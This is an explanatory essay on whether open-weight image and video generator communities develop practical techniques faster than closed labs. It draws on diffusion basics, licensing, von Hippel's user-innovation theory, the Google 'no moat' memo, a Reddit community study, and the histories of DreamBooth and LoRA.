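# Open-source and corporate development of image and video generators: who discovers what works in practice

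## What open and closed models let an outsider do

An image or video generator is a program that turns a written description (the prompt) into a picture or a short clip. Most of the leading ones are diffusion models, which start from random noise and clean it up until a picture appears. Some companies, including Stability AI and Alibaba, have released *open-weight* models, meaning they published the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model themselves. Other companies, such as Midjourney, have *closed* models. They keep the weights on their own servers, and customers use the models through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests.

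Enthusiasts for open-weight models often claim that people who have the weights develop practical techniques and build tools around them faster than closed laboratories do. To judge this claim, it helps to know which experiments open and closed models each allow, and that depends on how a diffusion model works.

### From noise to picture

To train a diffusion model, developers add varying amounts of noise to a large collection of captioned pictures and train a neural network to predict the noise. (Many newer models instead predict the direction from noise towards picture, which is closely related, and people use them in much the same way.) To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the software subtracts part of that estimate, and the slightly cleaner result goes back into the network. Each pass is called a sampling step. A short piece of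 ordinary code, the sampler, sets how much noise to remove at each step, and whoever runs the model chooses the number of steps. Using fewer steps saves time but can leave visible defects. The controlled comparisons in *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study that comes with its own image model, used 250 steps per picture, probably more than most people at home would wait for.

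A separate network, the text encoder, converts the words of the prompt into lists of numbers. ComfyAnonymous and Kosinski (2025) explained in *ComfyUI Workshop with ComfyAnonymous and Jedrick Kosinski* that the encoder is separate so that the image network has to learn only the encoder's output rather than human language.

Left to itself, the network follows the prompt rather loosely. Most systems correct for this with guidance. At each step the network makes two estimates of the noise, one for the prompt and one for a negative prompt, which lists things to avoid or stays empty. The software then combines them:

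$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{neg}} + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{pos}} - \epsilon_{\text{neg}})$$

Here $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s = 1$ the negative term cancels and only the prompt guides the result. ComfyAnonymous tried this on stage and called the picture "very chaotic". Larger values push the result further towards the prompt and away from the negative prompt. Zeng and colleagues use 12.

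All of this happens on a compressed version of the picture. Stable Diffusion, the open-weight model that Stability AI released in 2022, shrinks a 512 by 512 picture with three colour values per pixel to a 64 by 64 grid with four values per cell, so the network handles 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432. A decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels. ComfyAnonymous attributes much of Stable Diffusion's popularity to this reduction, since earlier models that worked directly on pixels were slow.

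The sampler and the guidance formula are ordinary code outside the network, so anyone who runs the model on their own machine can rewrite either one without training anything. ComfyAnonymous did this in front of an audience by adding a component that changed only the guidance calculation.

A video generator starts from noise that covers a whole clip, and the network has to clean the frames jointly so that details such as a face stay consistent between them. This takes far more memory and computation than generating an image, but the procedure is otherwise the same. The workshop included a workflow (a saved chain of operations) for Wan 2.1, an open-weight video model from Alibaba. It looked much like the one for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used the same sampling component with different settings. Kosinski could show the workflow but not run it, because the laptop didn't have the model files,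 which take up about 60 gigabytes.

### Five degrees of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six ways to release a model, from fully closed to fully open. Two of them, keeping the model secret and releasing it in stages, matter little to someone who wants to experiment today. Licences matter more, so the levels below separate downloadable models by licence.

| What the outsider gets | Change the prompt | Change the sampling | Read internal values | Train further | Repeat the original training |
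|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An app | Yes | Only the settings on offer | No | Rarely | No |
| An API | Yes, in bulk | Only the settings on offer | No | Only as a service from the owner | No |
| Weights under a restrictive licence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the licence | No |
| Weights under a free licence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weights, data and training code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with enough computing power |

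An outsider using an app such as Midjourney's, which is available through a website or the chat service Discord, can change only the prompt and the settings the owner provides. People can still learn a good deal about which phrasings produce which looks. An API makes this faster, because a script can send a thousand prompts that differ in one word and count the results. But the owner sees every request and, as Solaiman points out, can limit the rate of requests or monitor for behaviour it dislikes.

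An outsider who has a model's weights can examine and change how it works. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "black-box" access, which allows only queries, from "white-box" access, which includes the weights and the values that pass through the network as it runs. The paper is about safety audits, where white-box access permits stronger attacks, closer interpretation and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). The same capabilities are useful to someone who only wants better pictures. They can see which words in the prompt affect which part of the image, replace the text encoder or decoder, or train an adapter, a small file of extra weights that teaches the model a new face or style. LoRA is the most common method for training one. They can also switch off the content filter, which Solaiman counts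 among the drawbacks of this kind of release.

The licence determines whether a user may sell the pictures, host the model for others or pass on a modified version, but not what the computer will do, so it matters more to a start-up than to a hobbyist. Hardware is often the harder limit, and most users still work with small models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied downloads of text, image and all other types of model from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The average model downloaded in 2025 had 20.8 billion parameters (individual weights), but the median had only 406 million, up from 326 million in 2023.

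With the access described in the last row of the table, outsiders can investigate questions that they cannot settle with weights alone. Zeng and colleagues at Princeton ran more than 300 controlled training experiments, changing one choice at a time. In one, they cut the number of different training pictures from 88.1 million to 4.4 million, and the score on DPG-Bench, a test of how closely pictures follow detailed prompts, fell only from 85.56 to 84.67. Nobody outside Alibaba can run that experiment on its open-weight Qwen-Image, because the training data are not public. Few people could repeat the Princeton work either, because it took over 700,000 hours on Google's TPU chips, and a Google programme for researchers supplied most of the computing.

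Until recently, another reason to ignore fully open image models was that they were much worse. On LongText-Bench, a test of legible writing inside pictures, the best earlier fully open model in Zeng and colleagues' comparison scored 0.153, while Qwen-Image scored 0.943. Their own model scores 0.922, though they concede that its pictures still look noticeably worse overall than those of the leading open-weight models.

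### Why "open source" is a bigger claim than "open weights"

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in 2024. It requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. The developer must also publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. People who use these models tend to call all of them open source, but a model with published weights doesn't meet the definition if its licence bans commercial use or its developer gives no account of the data.

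The definition does not always require developers to release the training data, since some data cannot lawfully be shared. The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that a neural network's training data *are* its source code, so a definition that allows secret data makes no sense. Few releases meet even this looser standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes most so-called open-source models as open-weight, because their developers hold back the training code and datasets. Disclosure is also declining. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in the period to 2022 to 39.8% in 2025, when models with undisclosed data overtook them at 43.1%.

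The Open Source Initiative's page about open weights says that they limit outside contributors to "superficial fine-tuning rather than in-depth improvements". That seems too dismissive for image generators, because outsiders can rewrite the guidance calculation, which isn't fine-tuning, without the data or the training code. The criticism is stronger when outsiders want to know why a base model (the large model on which people build adapters and tools) draws hands badly or leaves out half of what a prompt describes. The cause may lie in the captions or the choice of training pictures, and a user with only the weights can fix the fault without ever finding its cause.

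### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion in 2022

In April 2022, OpenAI gave a limited number of trusted users access to DALL-E 2, its image generator. By 18 May, those users had made over 3 million images, and OpenAI said it would admit up to 1,000 more people a week (*DALL·E 2 research preview update*, 2022). On 20 July, it introduced paid access and announced invitations for a million people on the waitlist. Users got 50 free credits in the first month and 15 each month after that, and could buy 115 more for $15 (*DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). OpenAI removed the waitlist in September but opened an API to developers in general only on 3 November. In *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022), it stressed that the API came with filters for content such as hate symbols and gore.

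OpenAI said it let people in slowly to learn how they would use and misuse the system before giving more of them access. *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) credits artists' feedback with inspiring outpainting, a feature that continues a picture beyond its original edges. But the artists could only ask for such a feature, and OpenAI's engineers had to decide that it was worth building and add it to the product.

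Stable Diffusion also started with a staged release. In its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Stability AI offered the weights to researchers first, through Hugging Face, and named Patrick Esser of the start-up Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich as the leaders of the work. Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days after the first hosted release. The public release followed on 22 August. A week later, in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, the developer Simon Willison (2022) contrasted it with DALL-E, writing that "they released the whole thing". Training had cost about $600,000, more than almost any hobbyist could afford, but the finished model ran on a good gaming graphics card. Its training pictures came from LAION-5B, a public dataset that a German non-profit had assembled, so its training data was more open than that of most later open-weight models.

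### Where users work, and who they are

At first, Stable Diffusion ran only from a command line. On the day of its public release, a programmer who goes by AUTOMATIC1111 published the first version of a web interface for it on the code-sharing site GitHub. The interface has on-screen controls for each of the model's settings and accepts extensions from other programmers. It became one of the two most popular ways to run the model. When Stable Diffusion was released, DALL-E 2 still had a waitlist, which ended a month later.

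The other is ComfyUI, which appeared in January 2023. It shows the process as a diagram of boxes ("nodes"), such as the text encoder, the sampler and the decoder, which the user connects with lines. ComfyUI stores the whole workflow inside each picture it makes, so anyone who drags the file into the program gets that exact workflow. The company reported that in mid-2025 ComfyUI had three to four million active users, and that about 3,000 developers had written 22,000 extra nodes for it. Since 2025, users have also been able to call closed models through ComfyUI, but the nodes for these models only send requests to the owner's server.

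People share finished models and adapters on Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models of all types, and on Civitai, which specialises in image and video models and shows them beside sample pictures. Much of the discussion about what works takes place on the Reddit forum r/StableDiffusion.

Open models come from a mix of companies, individuals and other groups, although writers often credit the results to "the community", a phrase that suggests amateurs. Longpre and colleagues found that models from individual accounts with no declared affiliation made up 38.7% of downloads on Hugging Face in 2025, and models from companies made up 37.0%. Volunteer groups, universities and non-profits accounted for most of the rest. In the period to 2022, the companies' share was 69.2%. These shares cover every type of model, and downloads are only a rough sign of use. An individual account may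 also belong to someone who trains models for a living.

These categories overlap. Lvmin Zhang, the researcher behind ControlNet (an add-on that makes a picture follow a sketch or a pose), also wrote Forge, a faster variant of AUTOMATIC1111's interface for people with modest graphics cards. ComfyUI began as one person's project. Six months later, Stability AI hired its creator and used the program for internal experiments. In June 2024, the creator left to start a company around it.

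## Inventing a method, making it usable and learning how to use it

Lvmin Zhang's two projects are different kinds of achievement. ControlNet was a new method, whereas Forge let people with modest graphics cards use methods that already existed. Someone who says that the open community discovers what works could mean either of these, or something else again. There are four possibilities:

- inventing a method, such as a new calculation or a new way to train
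- making a method run on ordinary hardware, by cutting the memory or time it needs
- packaging a method as a tool, so that people who don't program can use it
- learning which settings and uses give good results

These kinds of work differ in who could have got the same result the day before. If nobody could, whatever their equipment, the work is invention. If a studio with expensive servers could but a student with a gaming computer couldn't, it is hardware work. If the student could, but only by writing code, it is packaging. If anyone with the tool could have done it, had they known what to type or which slider to move, it is learning.

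Suppose a university group publishes a way to keep a character's jacket the same colour throughout a video clip. Nobody could do this before, so the group has invented a method, but its code needs a server card with 80 gigabytes of memory. Two weeks later a programmer stores the model's weights with fewer bits each (quantisation), and the model fits on a 16-gigabyte gaming card. This is hardware work, since someone with the larger card could already make the clip. Another programmer turns the code into a ComfyUI node with a slider marked "strength", which is packaging. Then a woman who makes music videos notices that any strength above 0.6 freezes the folds of the cloth, and that switching the node off for the last third of the sampling steps fixes this. She has written no code, but her advice may be why most people get a usable clip.

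The test sorts work by what other people gained from it, however clever it was. A new sampler that gives the same picture in a tenth of the steps counts as hardware work, even if its mathematics is original.

The four kinds also differ in whether the two sides are competing. A closed laboratory that runs its model on its own servers has little reason to make it fit on a gaming card, so users of open-weight models get there first almost by default. Both sides care about finding good settings, so comparing their speed is more informative there.

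### Why users innovate at all

The idea that users can out-invent the firms that supply them is much older than image generators. Eric von Hippel (2005) sets out the best-known theory of it in *Democratizing Innovation*. He defines users as people or firms that expect to benefit from using a product, and manufacturers as those that expect to benefit from selling it. Boeing is a manufacturer of aeroplanes but a user of machine tools. The definition doesn't depend on whether someone is an amateur, so an advertising agency that writes a ComfyUI node for its own campaigns is a user, while a hobbyist who trains adapters only to sell them is a manufacturer.

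A developer needs to know what people want, in what circumstances they will use the product, and how to build it. Users know more about their needs and circumstances, while manufacturers know more about how to build the product. Both kinds of knowledge are expensive to transfer to someone else in a form they can use, and von Hippel calls such information "sticky".

His best illustration is a machine for placing chips on circuit boards. A computer manufacturer ordered it from an outside group, which tested the machine's camera on green sample boards from the factory. The machine kept failing in the factory, and investigators found that the camera couldn't read the metal patterns on light yellow boards. The factory staff knew that the colours varied but not that it mattered, and the developers hadn't thought to ask. A longer specification wouldn't have prevented this, because a board has too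 many properties to list and the colour became important only when the developers chose a camera.

Something similar probably happens with pictures. An illustrator may know at a glance that a generated hand is wrong for her comic but be unable to write a rule that an engineer could use.

If users and manufacturers each work mainly with what they already know, users should come up with new functions and manufacturers should improve existing ones. Von Hippel and a colleague found roughly this when they traced 64 improvements to two types of scientific instrument. Users had developed 82% of the improvements that let an instrument do something new, but only 13% of those that made it more convenient or reliable. Users and manufacturers contributed about equally to improvements in sensitivity, resolution or accuracy. Profit could also explain the pattern, since manufacturers may have focused on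 the improvements they expected to earn the most. A later study by Ogawa controlled for expected profit across 24 inventory-management innovations at the Japanese branch of Seven-Eleven and its supplier NEC, and the effect of sticky (hard-to-transfer) information remained.

These results count slightly against the view that the open community makes better tools, because packaging is largely a matter of convenience. AUTOMATIC1111's web interface is an exception. A likely reason is that Stability AI had left the packaging to others.

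Users also need easy ways to experiment. Von Hippel and two colleagues surveyed 291 mountain bikers in a region known for new riding styles, and 19% said they had built new or modified equipment for themselves. One had noticed that when he took his feet off the pedals in mid-air, the pedals spun and he couldn't find them again before landing. Only skilled riders meet this problem, but they can reproduce it during ordinary practice and try a different fix each time. Someone who makes fifty pictures a day for her own comic can likewise try a different sampler on some of them with very little extra effort, because she would be making the pictures anyway.

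Innovation of this kind can spread quickly when the users know each other. In 1978 the windsurfer Larry Stanley fitted footstraps to his board so he could jump waves without losing the board. About ten friends sailed together, and by his account they had various kinds of footstraps on their boards within a day or two.

Many such inventors give their designs away, which von Hippel calls free revealing. He thinks patenting a design or keeping it secret is usually worse, because patents cost thousands of dollars and a secret lasts only until somebody with less to lose gives away something similar. Inventors who share also get improvements back from other people.

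Only a minority of users develop or modify products. The share was between 10% and nearly 40% in the studies that von Hippel collected, but about half of those studies were not meant to give representative figures, and several looked at enthusiasts. Baldwin and von Hippel (2011), in *Modeling a Paradigm Shift*, cite a representative survey of British consumers in which the share was 6.2%.

### When users or volunteers can do without a firm

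Baldwin and von Hippel ask when an innovation is worth pursuing for a single user, for a firm that sells to many customers (a "producer"), and for a group of volunteers who share their designs. They focus on the cost of designing it, $d$, and the cost of communicating with people outside one's own organisation, $c$.

A single user needs nobody else's agreement, so communication doesn't matter. She goes ahead if the design is worth more to her than it costs:

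$$v_s > d_s$$

A producer can spread the design cost over many buyers, but has to find out what they want and tell them about the product. If it sells $Q^*$ units at its best price $p^*$ (after the costs of production and of making the sale), it goes ahead when

$$p^*Q^* > d_p + c_p$$

For volunteers, the calculation is about what they get back. Suppose person $i$ has made her own part of a tool and would value the rest at $v_{oi}$, but can't build it at a reasonable cost. Each other member $j$ has some probability $\rho_j$ of responding, and would supply a fraction $\phi_j$ of what is missing. Sharing is worth her while if

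$$\sum_{j \neq i} \rho_j \, \phi_j \, v_{oi} > c_i$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the missing parts are worth $100 to her, and that each of 20 other people has a one in ten chance of responding with a twentieth of them. The expected return is 20 × 0.1 × 0.05 × $100, or $10. If a post takes $2 worth of her time, she should write it. Printing a manual and mailing it to 20 addresses would cost more than she could expect to get back. This is why Baldwin and von Hippel credit the internet so heavily for open collaboration.

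If each person contributes a part that is worth making for its own sake, a group of $N$ people can produce a design about $N$ times as large as one person could. The design has to be modular, so that people can work on one part without constantly checking on the others, and the members must not be competing with each other over it.

ComfyUI's nodes fit these conditions well, since a programmer can write one in an evening without consulting whoever wrote the other 22,000. Training a base model doesn't, because no individual user would have got $600,000 of value out of Stable Diffusion, and a training run is hard to split into pieces that strangers can do separately. On this analysis, producers should supply the base models and users should supply much of what surrounds them. Baldwin and von Hippel call such mixtures hybrids, and give the example of computer games in which a firm builds the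 engine and players write modifications.

One of their simplifications suits image and video generators less well. They treat the cost of producing an information product as the cost of copying it, which is close to zero. Copying a video model is cheap, but generating each clip takes computing power, which a firm with a data centre can often supply at a lower price than a person with one graphics card. When a producer offers something good enough for less than users would spend making their own, some people who might have innovated become customers instead.

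### "We have no moat"

In spring 2023 an engineer at Google applied much the same reasoning to AI, much more heatedly, in an internal memo. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, after an anonymous person had shared it on a public Discord server, and added that they disagreed with it. A moat, in the investor Warren Buffett's sense, is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*, named the writer as Luke Sernau and reported that the memo had circulated inside Google since early April.

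Sernau's main subject was language models. Meta had given selected people access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week somebody leaked the weights. Sernau listed what followed almost day by day. On 12 March a programmer got LLaMA running, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card. A day later people had a way to fine-tune it within hours on one gaming card, and on 18 March a quantised version ran at a practical speed on a MacBook. Sernau concluded from this that open source was "lapping" Google and that people would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were comparable. He wanted Google to publish the weights of some small models and learn from what outsiders did with them.

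He thought Google should have seen this coming, because it had already happened with pictures. He wrote that people had built interfaces and marketplaces around Stable Diffusion and added it to other products because its weights were open, and that nothing similar had happened with DALL-E. Cheap fine-tuning with LoRA had let individuals join in, and OpenAI's product had become "increasingly irrelevant". He also made von Hippel's point about needs, apparently without knowing it. He saw the image models people had made, from anime to landscape generators, as the work of users "deeply immersed in their particular subgenre" whose knowledge Google couldn't match.

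The memo is good evidence of how things looked to one well-placed person, but weak evidence about image generators. Sernau gave no dates for the Stable Diffusion tools and no measure of DALL-E's decline. Most of the events in his LLaMA timeline are hardware work or cheap fine-tuning rather than new methods, and that work relied heavily on companies. Meta had paid for the base model. Vicuna, a version that cost $300 to train, used ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, so it also depended on OpenAI. Sernau himself called Vicuna's evaluation method suspect.

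Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, accepted in July 2023 that the memo was genuine but rejected its conclusions. Roth reported in *That Google memo about having 'no moat' in AI was real* that Hassabis didn't believe open-source models would outpace Google's. He expected the competitive spirit of Google's researchers to take the company to the front of the field. This responds to Sernau's prediction about who would have the best models and the paying customers. Sernau could still be right that outsiders find more uses and build more tools, since a company can have the best model and still learn from hobbyists how to use it.

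### The argument for speed, and what can go wrong with it

Put together, the theory and the memo suggest the following argument about image and video tools:

1. Weights let an outsider run more kinds of experiment, at a lower cost per attempt, than an app or an API does.
2. Many people with different needs have the weights, and between them they try more variants than a laboratory's staff can.
3. They share their results, and others combine these with their own work.
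4. Firms with closed models can't do the same, or choose not to.

So practical techniques and tools appear sooner around open-weight models than they do in closed laboratories.

The problem with the first premise is that the laboratory also has the weights, as well as the training data and far more computing power. Its staff can run every experiment that an outsider can, and individuals cannot run some of the most informative ones. *Seizing the Means of Production* (Abuzuraiq and Pasquier, 2024) distinguishes three things that artists do with image models. They can navigate a model, for instance by prompting it, adapt it by further training, or "craft" one by changing its architecture. In practice, artists can craft only small models. Even an image model that researchers designed to be cheap to train cost $26,000, a fraction of the cost of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

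A defender of the argument can reply that much useful knowledge comes from navigating and adapting. Some crafting is also possible without training a new network from scratch, since artists can blend two trained networks or alter one as it runs. But the premise compares two groups of outsiders, those with weights and those without. To reach a conclusion about laboratories, the argument has to rely on the number of people involved.

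A popular closed service may have more users than any open-weight model, and its owner can log every prompt and see which pictures people download. It could test two default settings on thousands of customers in an afternoon, while hobbyists repeat each other's experiments without knowing it. But customers can vary only what the service lets them vary, so the owner can't learn from their prompts that a different guidance calculation would have worked better. The owner also can't tell from a log why somebody discarded a picture. The owner's logs are probably better for finding defaults that suit most people, while users who have the weights probably do better on needs that few people share.

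Sharing has drawbacks that enthusiasts tend to overlook. A tip that worked on three pictures can spread as fast as one tested on three hundred, and the person who posts it may not know how well it was tested. People also hold things back. In a study of library search software that von Hippel describes, users had revealed only 56% of their modifications. Sports enthusiasts in more competitive communities were less willing to share, and people who sell adapters or charge for commissions have a similar reason to keep a good workflow private.

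The library users who kept their modifications to themselves mostly said that they had no convenient place to post them or thought them too specialised to interest anyone. ComfyUI makes sharing easier because the original picture file contains the workflow, so anyone who posts the file shares the workflow too, even if they didn't intend to write it up. Someone who doubts the result can load the file and rerun it, provided they have the same models and nodes. This makes checking easy, but people may still not do it.

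The fourth premise is the weakest as it stands. A closed laboratory can read the same forums, copy what it finds there and hire skilled users. Firms can also search for inventive users deliberately. At the manufacturer 3M, managers forecast average annual sales of $146 million for product ideas from projects that did this, against $18 million for ideas from the usual process. A company can also give customers a design toolkit and keep the underlying technology to itself. According to von Hippel, customers were using such toolkits to design more than $15 billion worth of custom chips a year by 2003. An API that lets customers fine-tune a closed image model is a similar toolkit.

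A defender can say that a firm that copies a technique has come second. Firms also tend to ignore needs that too few customers share, and a toolkit allows only the experiments its designer thought to include. These points support a weaker premise, that closed firms usually serve small groups of users more slowly than those users serve themselves.

Counting public posts and releases makes open-source development look faster than it is, by an amount that outsiders can't measure. Hobbyists post on the day something works, but a corporate laboratory may find the same thing months earlier and not disclose it until it ships a product, if at all.

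Even if we grant all four premises, the conclusion is most convincing for settings and uses, where each attempt takes little effort and users are the ones who know what looks right. It is also plausible for hardware work and packaging, which divide easily into small jobs. It is much weaker for new methods, particularly when someone has to train a large model to find out whether the idea works.

### A study of people who run models at home

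Direct evidence about how such communities work is scarce. The closest study, *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026), examined r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run open-weight models on their own machines. The forum deals mainly with language models, though a few threads concern speech or pictures.

The researchers collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, and used software to group the posts by topic. They chose heavily discussed threads for close reading (134 posts by their main count) from 23 relevant topics and some posts that the software couldn't place. One researcher labelled passages by theme, and the others met regularly to question the labels.

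The forum's members gave differing accounts of what experiments cost. One calculated that processing eight billion tokens (fragments of text) at home took $20 of electricity, against $400 from the cheapest online provider. Another worked out that a new Apple laptop would have to run a small model nonstop for six years before it became cheaper than using OpenAI's model. Both may be right, because the first figure leaves out the price of the machine. Experiments are cheap for people who already own the hardware, which helps to explain why gamers with large graphics cards started experimenting early.

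Members also valued control. Some complained that the owners of closed models had changed them without notice and broken prompts that used to work. This especially matters for learning settings, since advice about a model is less useful if the model may change next month. A file of weights stays the same until its owner replaces it. But members also complained that open models were difficult to install and conceded that closed models were generally more capable.

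Lee and colleagues' most useful finding is how one person's work becomes a group's. The cycle starts when somebody posts something valuable but incomplete. Others point out what is missing, and sometimes one of them supplies it. The developer of a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM, for example, couldn't afford to train larger versions. Several members donated computing power, trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and shared quantised copies. In another case, a member tested how much quality a model lost at different levels of quantisation, and others added their own results. When updates to the program llama.cpp kept breaking people's setups, an experienced member made a separate version, KoboldCpp, intended to stay stable.

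This looks much like the open collaboration that Baldwin and von Hippel describe, and it supports the premise that people share and combine results. But the counts in the paper's appendix suggest that talk is far more common than joint work. The researchers labelled 100 requests for more detail about a project and 87 suggestions for a future release. They found 53 updates posted to threads, but only nine cases of an author extending the work because of feedback, five offers of computing power or money, and four cases of somebody adding new test results. Much of the real work may happen on GitHub, where this method wouldn't detect it. Still, most people in the sample weren't building anything in the threads, and the median member left one comment.

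Selecting busy threads also favours projects that caught on, because posts that nobody answered would rarely enter the sample. The study has no closed laboratory for comparison, so it can show how the sharing works but not whether it is faster than closed development.

Lee and colleagues also complain about how much of the community's effort goes into fixing bugs in running new models, making quantised versions and building benchmarks, often because the company that released the model hadn't done so. They want companies to make their models work with popular tools from the first day, which would free volunteers for more original projects. If the same is true of image and video models, some of the activity after a release is work that a closed laboratory would have finished privately before launch.

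## How research papers became working tools

Many of the techniques that people use with open-weight image models began as research papers, some from companies that kept their own models closed. This section follows a few techniques from paper to tool to show how much the researchers left for outsiders to do. These techniques let people add a particular subject to a model, control the layout of a picture, and tell the model what to leave out.

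### Teaching a model one particular dog

A base model can't draw a particular dog from a prompt, because many dogs fit even a long description. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022), published by researchers at Google Research and Boston University on 25 August 2022, three days after the public release of Stable Diffusion, solved this by fine-tuning an image model on three to five photos of one subject. The model could then generate images of the same dog in a bucket or getting a haircut.

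Each training photo gets a label made of a rare word and an ordinary noun, such as "sks dog", and the rare word becomes the dog's name. Common words such as "special" worked less well because the model first had to unlearn their usual meaning. Random strings such as "xxy5syt00" had a similar problem, since the software may split them into single letters that the model already associates with other things.

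Labelling pictures of a particular dog with the noun "dog" lets the model use what it knows about dogs in general. Ruiz and colleagues tested the effect of the noun on five subjects by scoring how closely the generated pictures resembled the real subject. The pictures scored 0.744 with the correct noun, 0.454 with a wrong noun and 0.303 with no noun. When they labelled a backpack as a can, it sometimes came out cylindrical.

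Training on so few photos can also damage the model, which may start to draw every dog as this one. To prevent that, the researchers had the original model generate about 1,000 pictures of ordinary dogs and mixed them into the training. Training then minimises the sum of two errors:

$$L = L_{\text{photos}} + \lambda L_{\text{class}}$$

The first term is the error on the photos, and the second is the error on dogs the model had generated earlier. The weight $\lambda$ was 1. Adding the second term reduced how much other members of the class came to resemble the subject, from 0.664 to 0.493 on one measure. Likeness to the subject itself also fell slightly, from 0.712 to 0.684. Training took about 1,000 steps, or five minutes on one data-centre chip.

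Google developed DreamBooth on Imagen, its own image model, and had not released Imagen's weights. The paper gave full instructions, so outsiders applied the method to Stable Diffusion instead. A GitHub user called XavierXiao, who gave the University of Chicago as an affiliation, wrote the best-known early version, *Dreambooth-Stable-Diffusion*. Its catalogue entry on Ecosyste.ms dates the repository to 6 September, 12 days after the paper came out.

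Twelve days was a quick start, but XavierXiao was copying a method that Google's researchers had working before they wrote the paper. XavierXiao also had a good base in the published code for Textual Inversion, a method from the same summer that leaves the image network unchanged and learns only a new "word" for the subject.

The first versions of DreamBooth for Stable Diffusion needed more graphics memory than most hobbyists had, but other programmers soon reduced the requirement. Machine Learning Mastery's *Training Stable Diffusion with Dreambooth* explains how to run GitHub user ShivamShrirao's version on a Tesla T4, a modest graphics card available through Google's online notebook service, Colab. Another GitHub user, JoePenna, published his own variant.

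Google also benefited from an open-weight model. In a later revision of the DreamBooth paper, Ruiz and colleagues added results for Stable Diffusion, which were only slightly worse than Imagen's, with a likeness score of 0.668 against 0.696. They then used Stable Diffusion to compare DreamBooth with a rival method, Textual Inversion, on equal terms. A group of 72 judges preferred DreamBooth's likenesses in 68% of the questions and Textual Inversion's in 22%.

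### Making the result small enough to share

DreamBooth changes weights throughout the image network, so each new subject requires a separate copy of the model, several gigabytes in size. A comic artist with twenty characters would need twenty copies and couldn't easily put two characters in one picture.

Researchers at Microsoft had already dealt with the storage problem for language models. A fine-tuned copy of GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, took up 350 gigabytes. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021) proposed storing only a compressed version of the difference between the original model and the fine-tuned one.

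A typical layer in a neural network multiplies a list of numbers by a large matrix of weights, $W$. LoRA leaves $W$ alone and learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is the change:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

A matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns contains 589,824 numbers. If the rank $r$ is 8, $A$ has 8 rows and 768 columns, and $B$ has 768 rows and 8 columns. Each contains 6,144 numbers, so the adapter stores 12,288, about 2% of the original. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change, and dividing by $r$ reduces the need to adjust other settings when the rank changes.

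This saving limits what the adapter can learn. $A$ reduces the 768 inputs to 8 numbers, and $B$ spreads them over 768 outputs, so the adapter can use only eight combinations of its inputs. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such limit. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to one task needs only a few combinations, and their experiments on language models supported this. With rank 4 and adapters on only some of the matrices, the file for GPT-3 shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and the memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

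Training begins with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so $BA$ is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. After training, the user can add $BA$ to $W$ once and run the model at its normal speed, and can later subtract $BA$ to get the original back.

The technique is not specific to language. Hugging Face's *Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models (LoRA)* credits the programmer Simo Ryu with first applying it to Stable Diffusion. He thought the fine-tuned models people were sharing were too large to download and use. In his notes to the code, *Using LoRA to fine tune on illustration dataset*, he claims files of 1 to 6 megabytes and training twice as fast as DreamBooth's. He also says the results are sometimes better than those of full fine-tuning, but leaves a proper comparison for later.

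Ryu's port was in circulation by February 2023, about twenty months after the Microsoft paper. Stable Diffusion was not available to adapt for the first fourteen of those months, so the delay is not directly comparable to DreamBooth's twelve days.

Companies helped spread LoRA. Replicate, which rents out computers for running models, worked with Ryu to offer LoRA training through its API. According to Replicate's *Introducing LoRA*, training could take as little as eight minutes and produce a file of about 5 megabytes, compared with about twenty minutes and several gigabytes for DreamBooth. Replicate had a service to sell, but it also admitted that LoRA seemed better than DreamBooth at styles and worse at faces, which looked almost but not quite like the person.

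Hugging Face also worked with Ryu and added LoRA training scripts to Diffusers, its widely used software library for diffusion models, as Synced's *Hugging Face Releases LoRA Scripts for Efficient Stable Diffusion Fine-Tuning* (2023) reported in February. Hugging Face's guide includes a longer training run than Replicate's. The run used captioned pictures of Pokémon and took about five hours to complete 15,000 steps on a gaming card with 11 gigabytes of memory.

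By then hobbyists were using their own file formats. People who trained adapters for AUTOMATIC1111's interface, or with the training programs of a developer called Kohya, produced files that Hugging Face's Diffusers library couldn't read. Hugging Face had far more staff than the individual programmers who had set these formats, but it adapted Diffusers to read their files, with help from outside contributors. It warned that support was limited and that some adapters still gave odd results.

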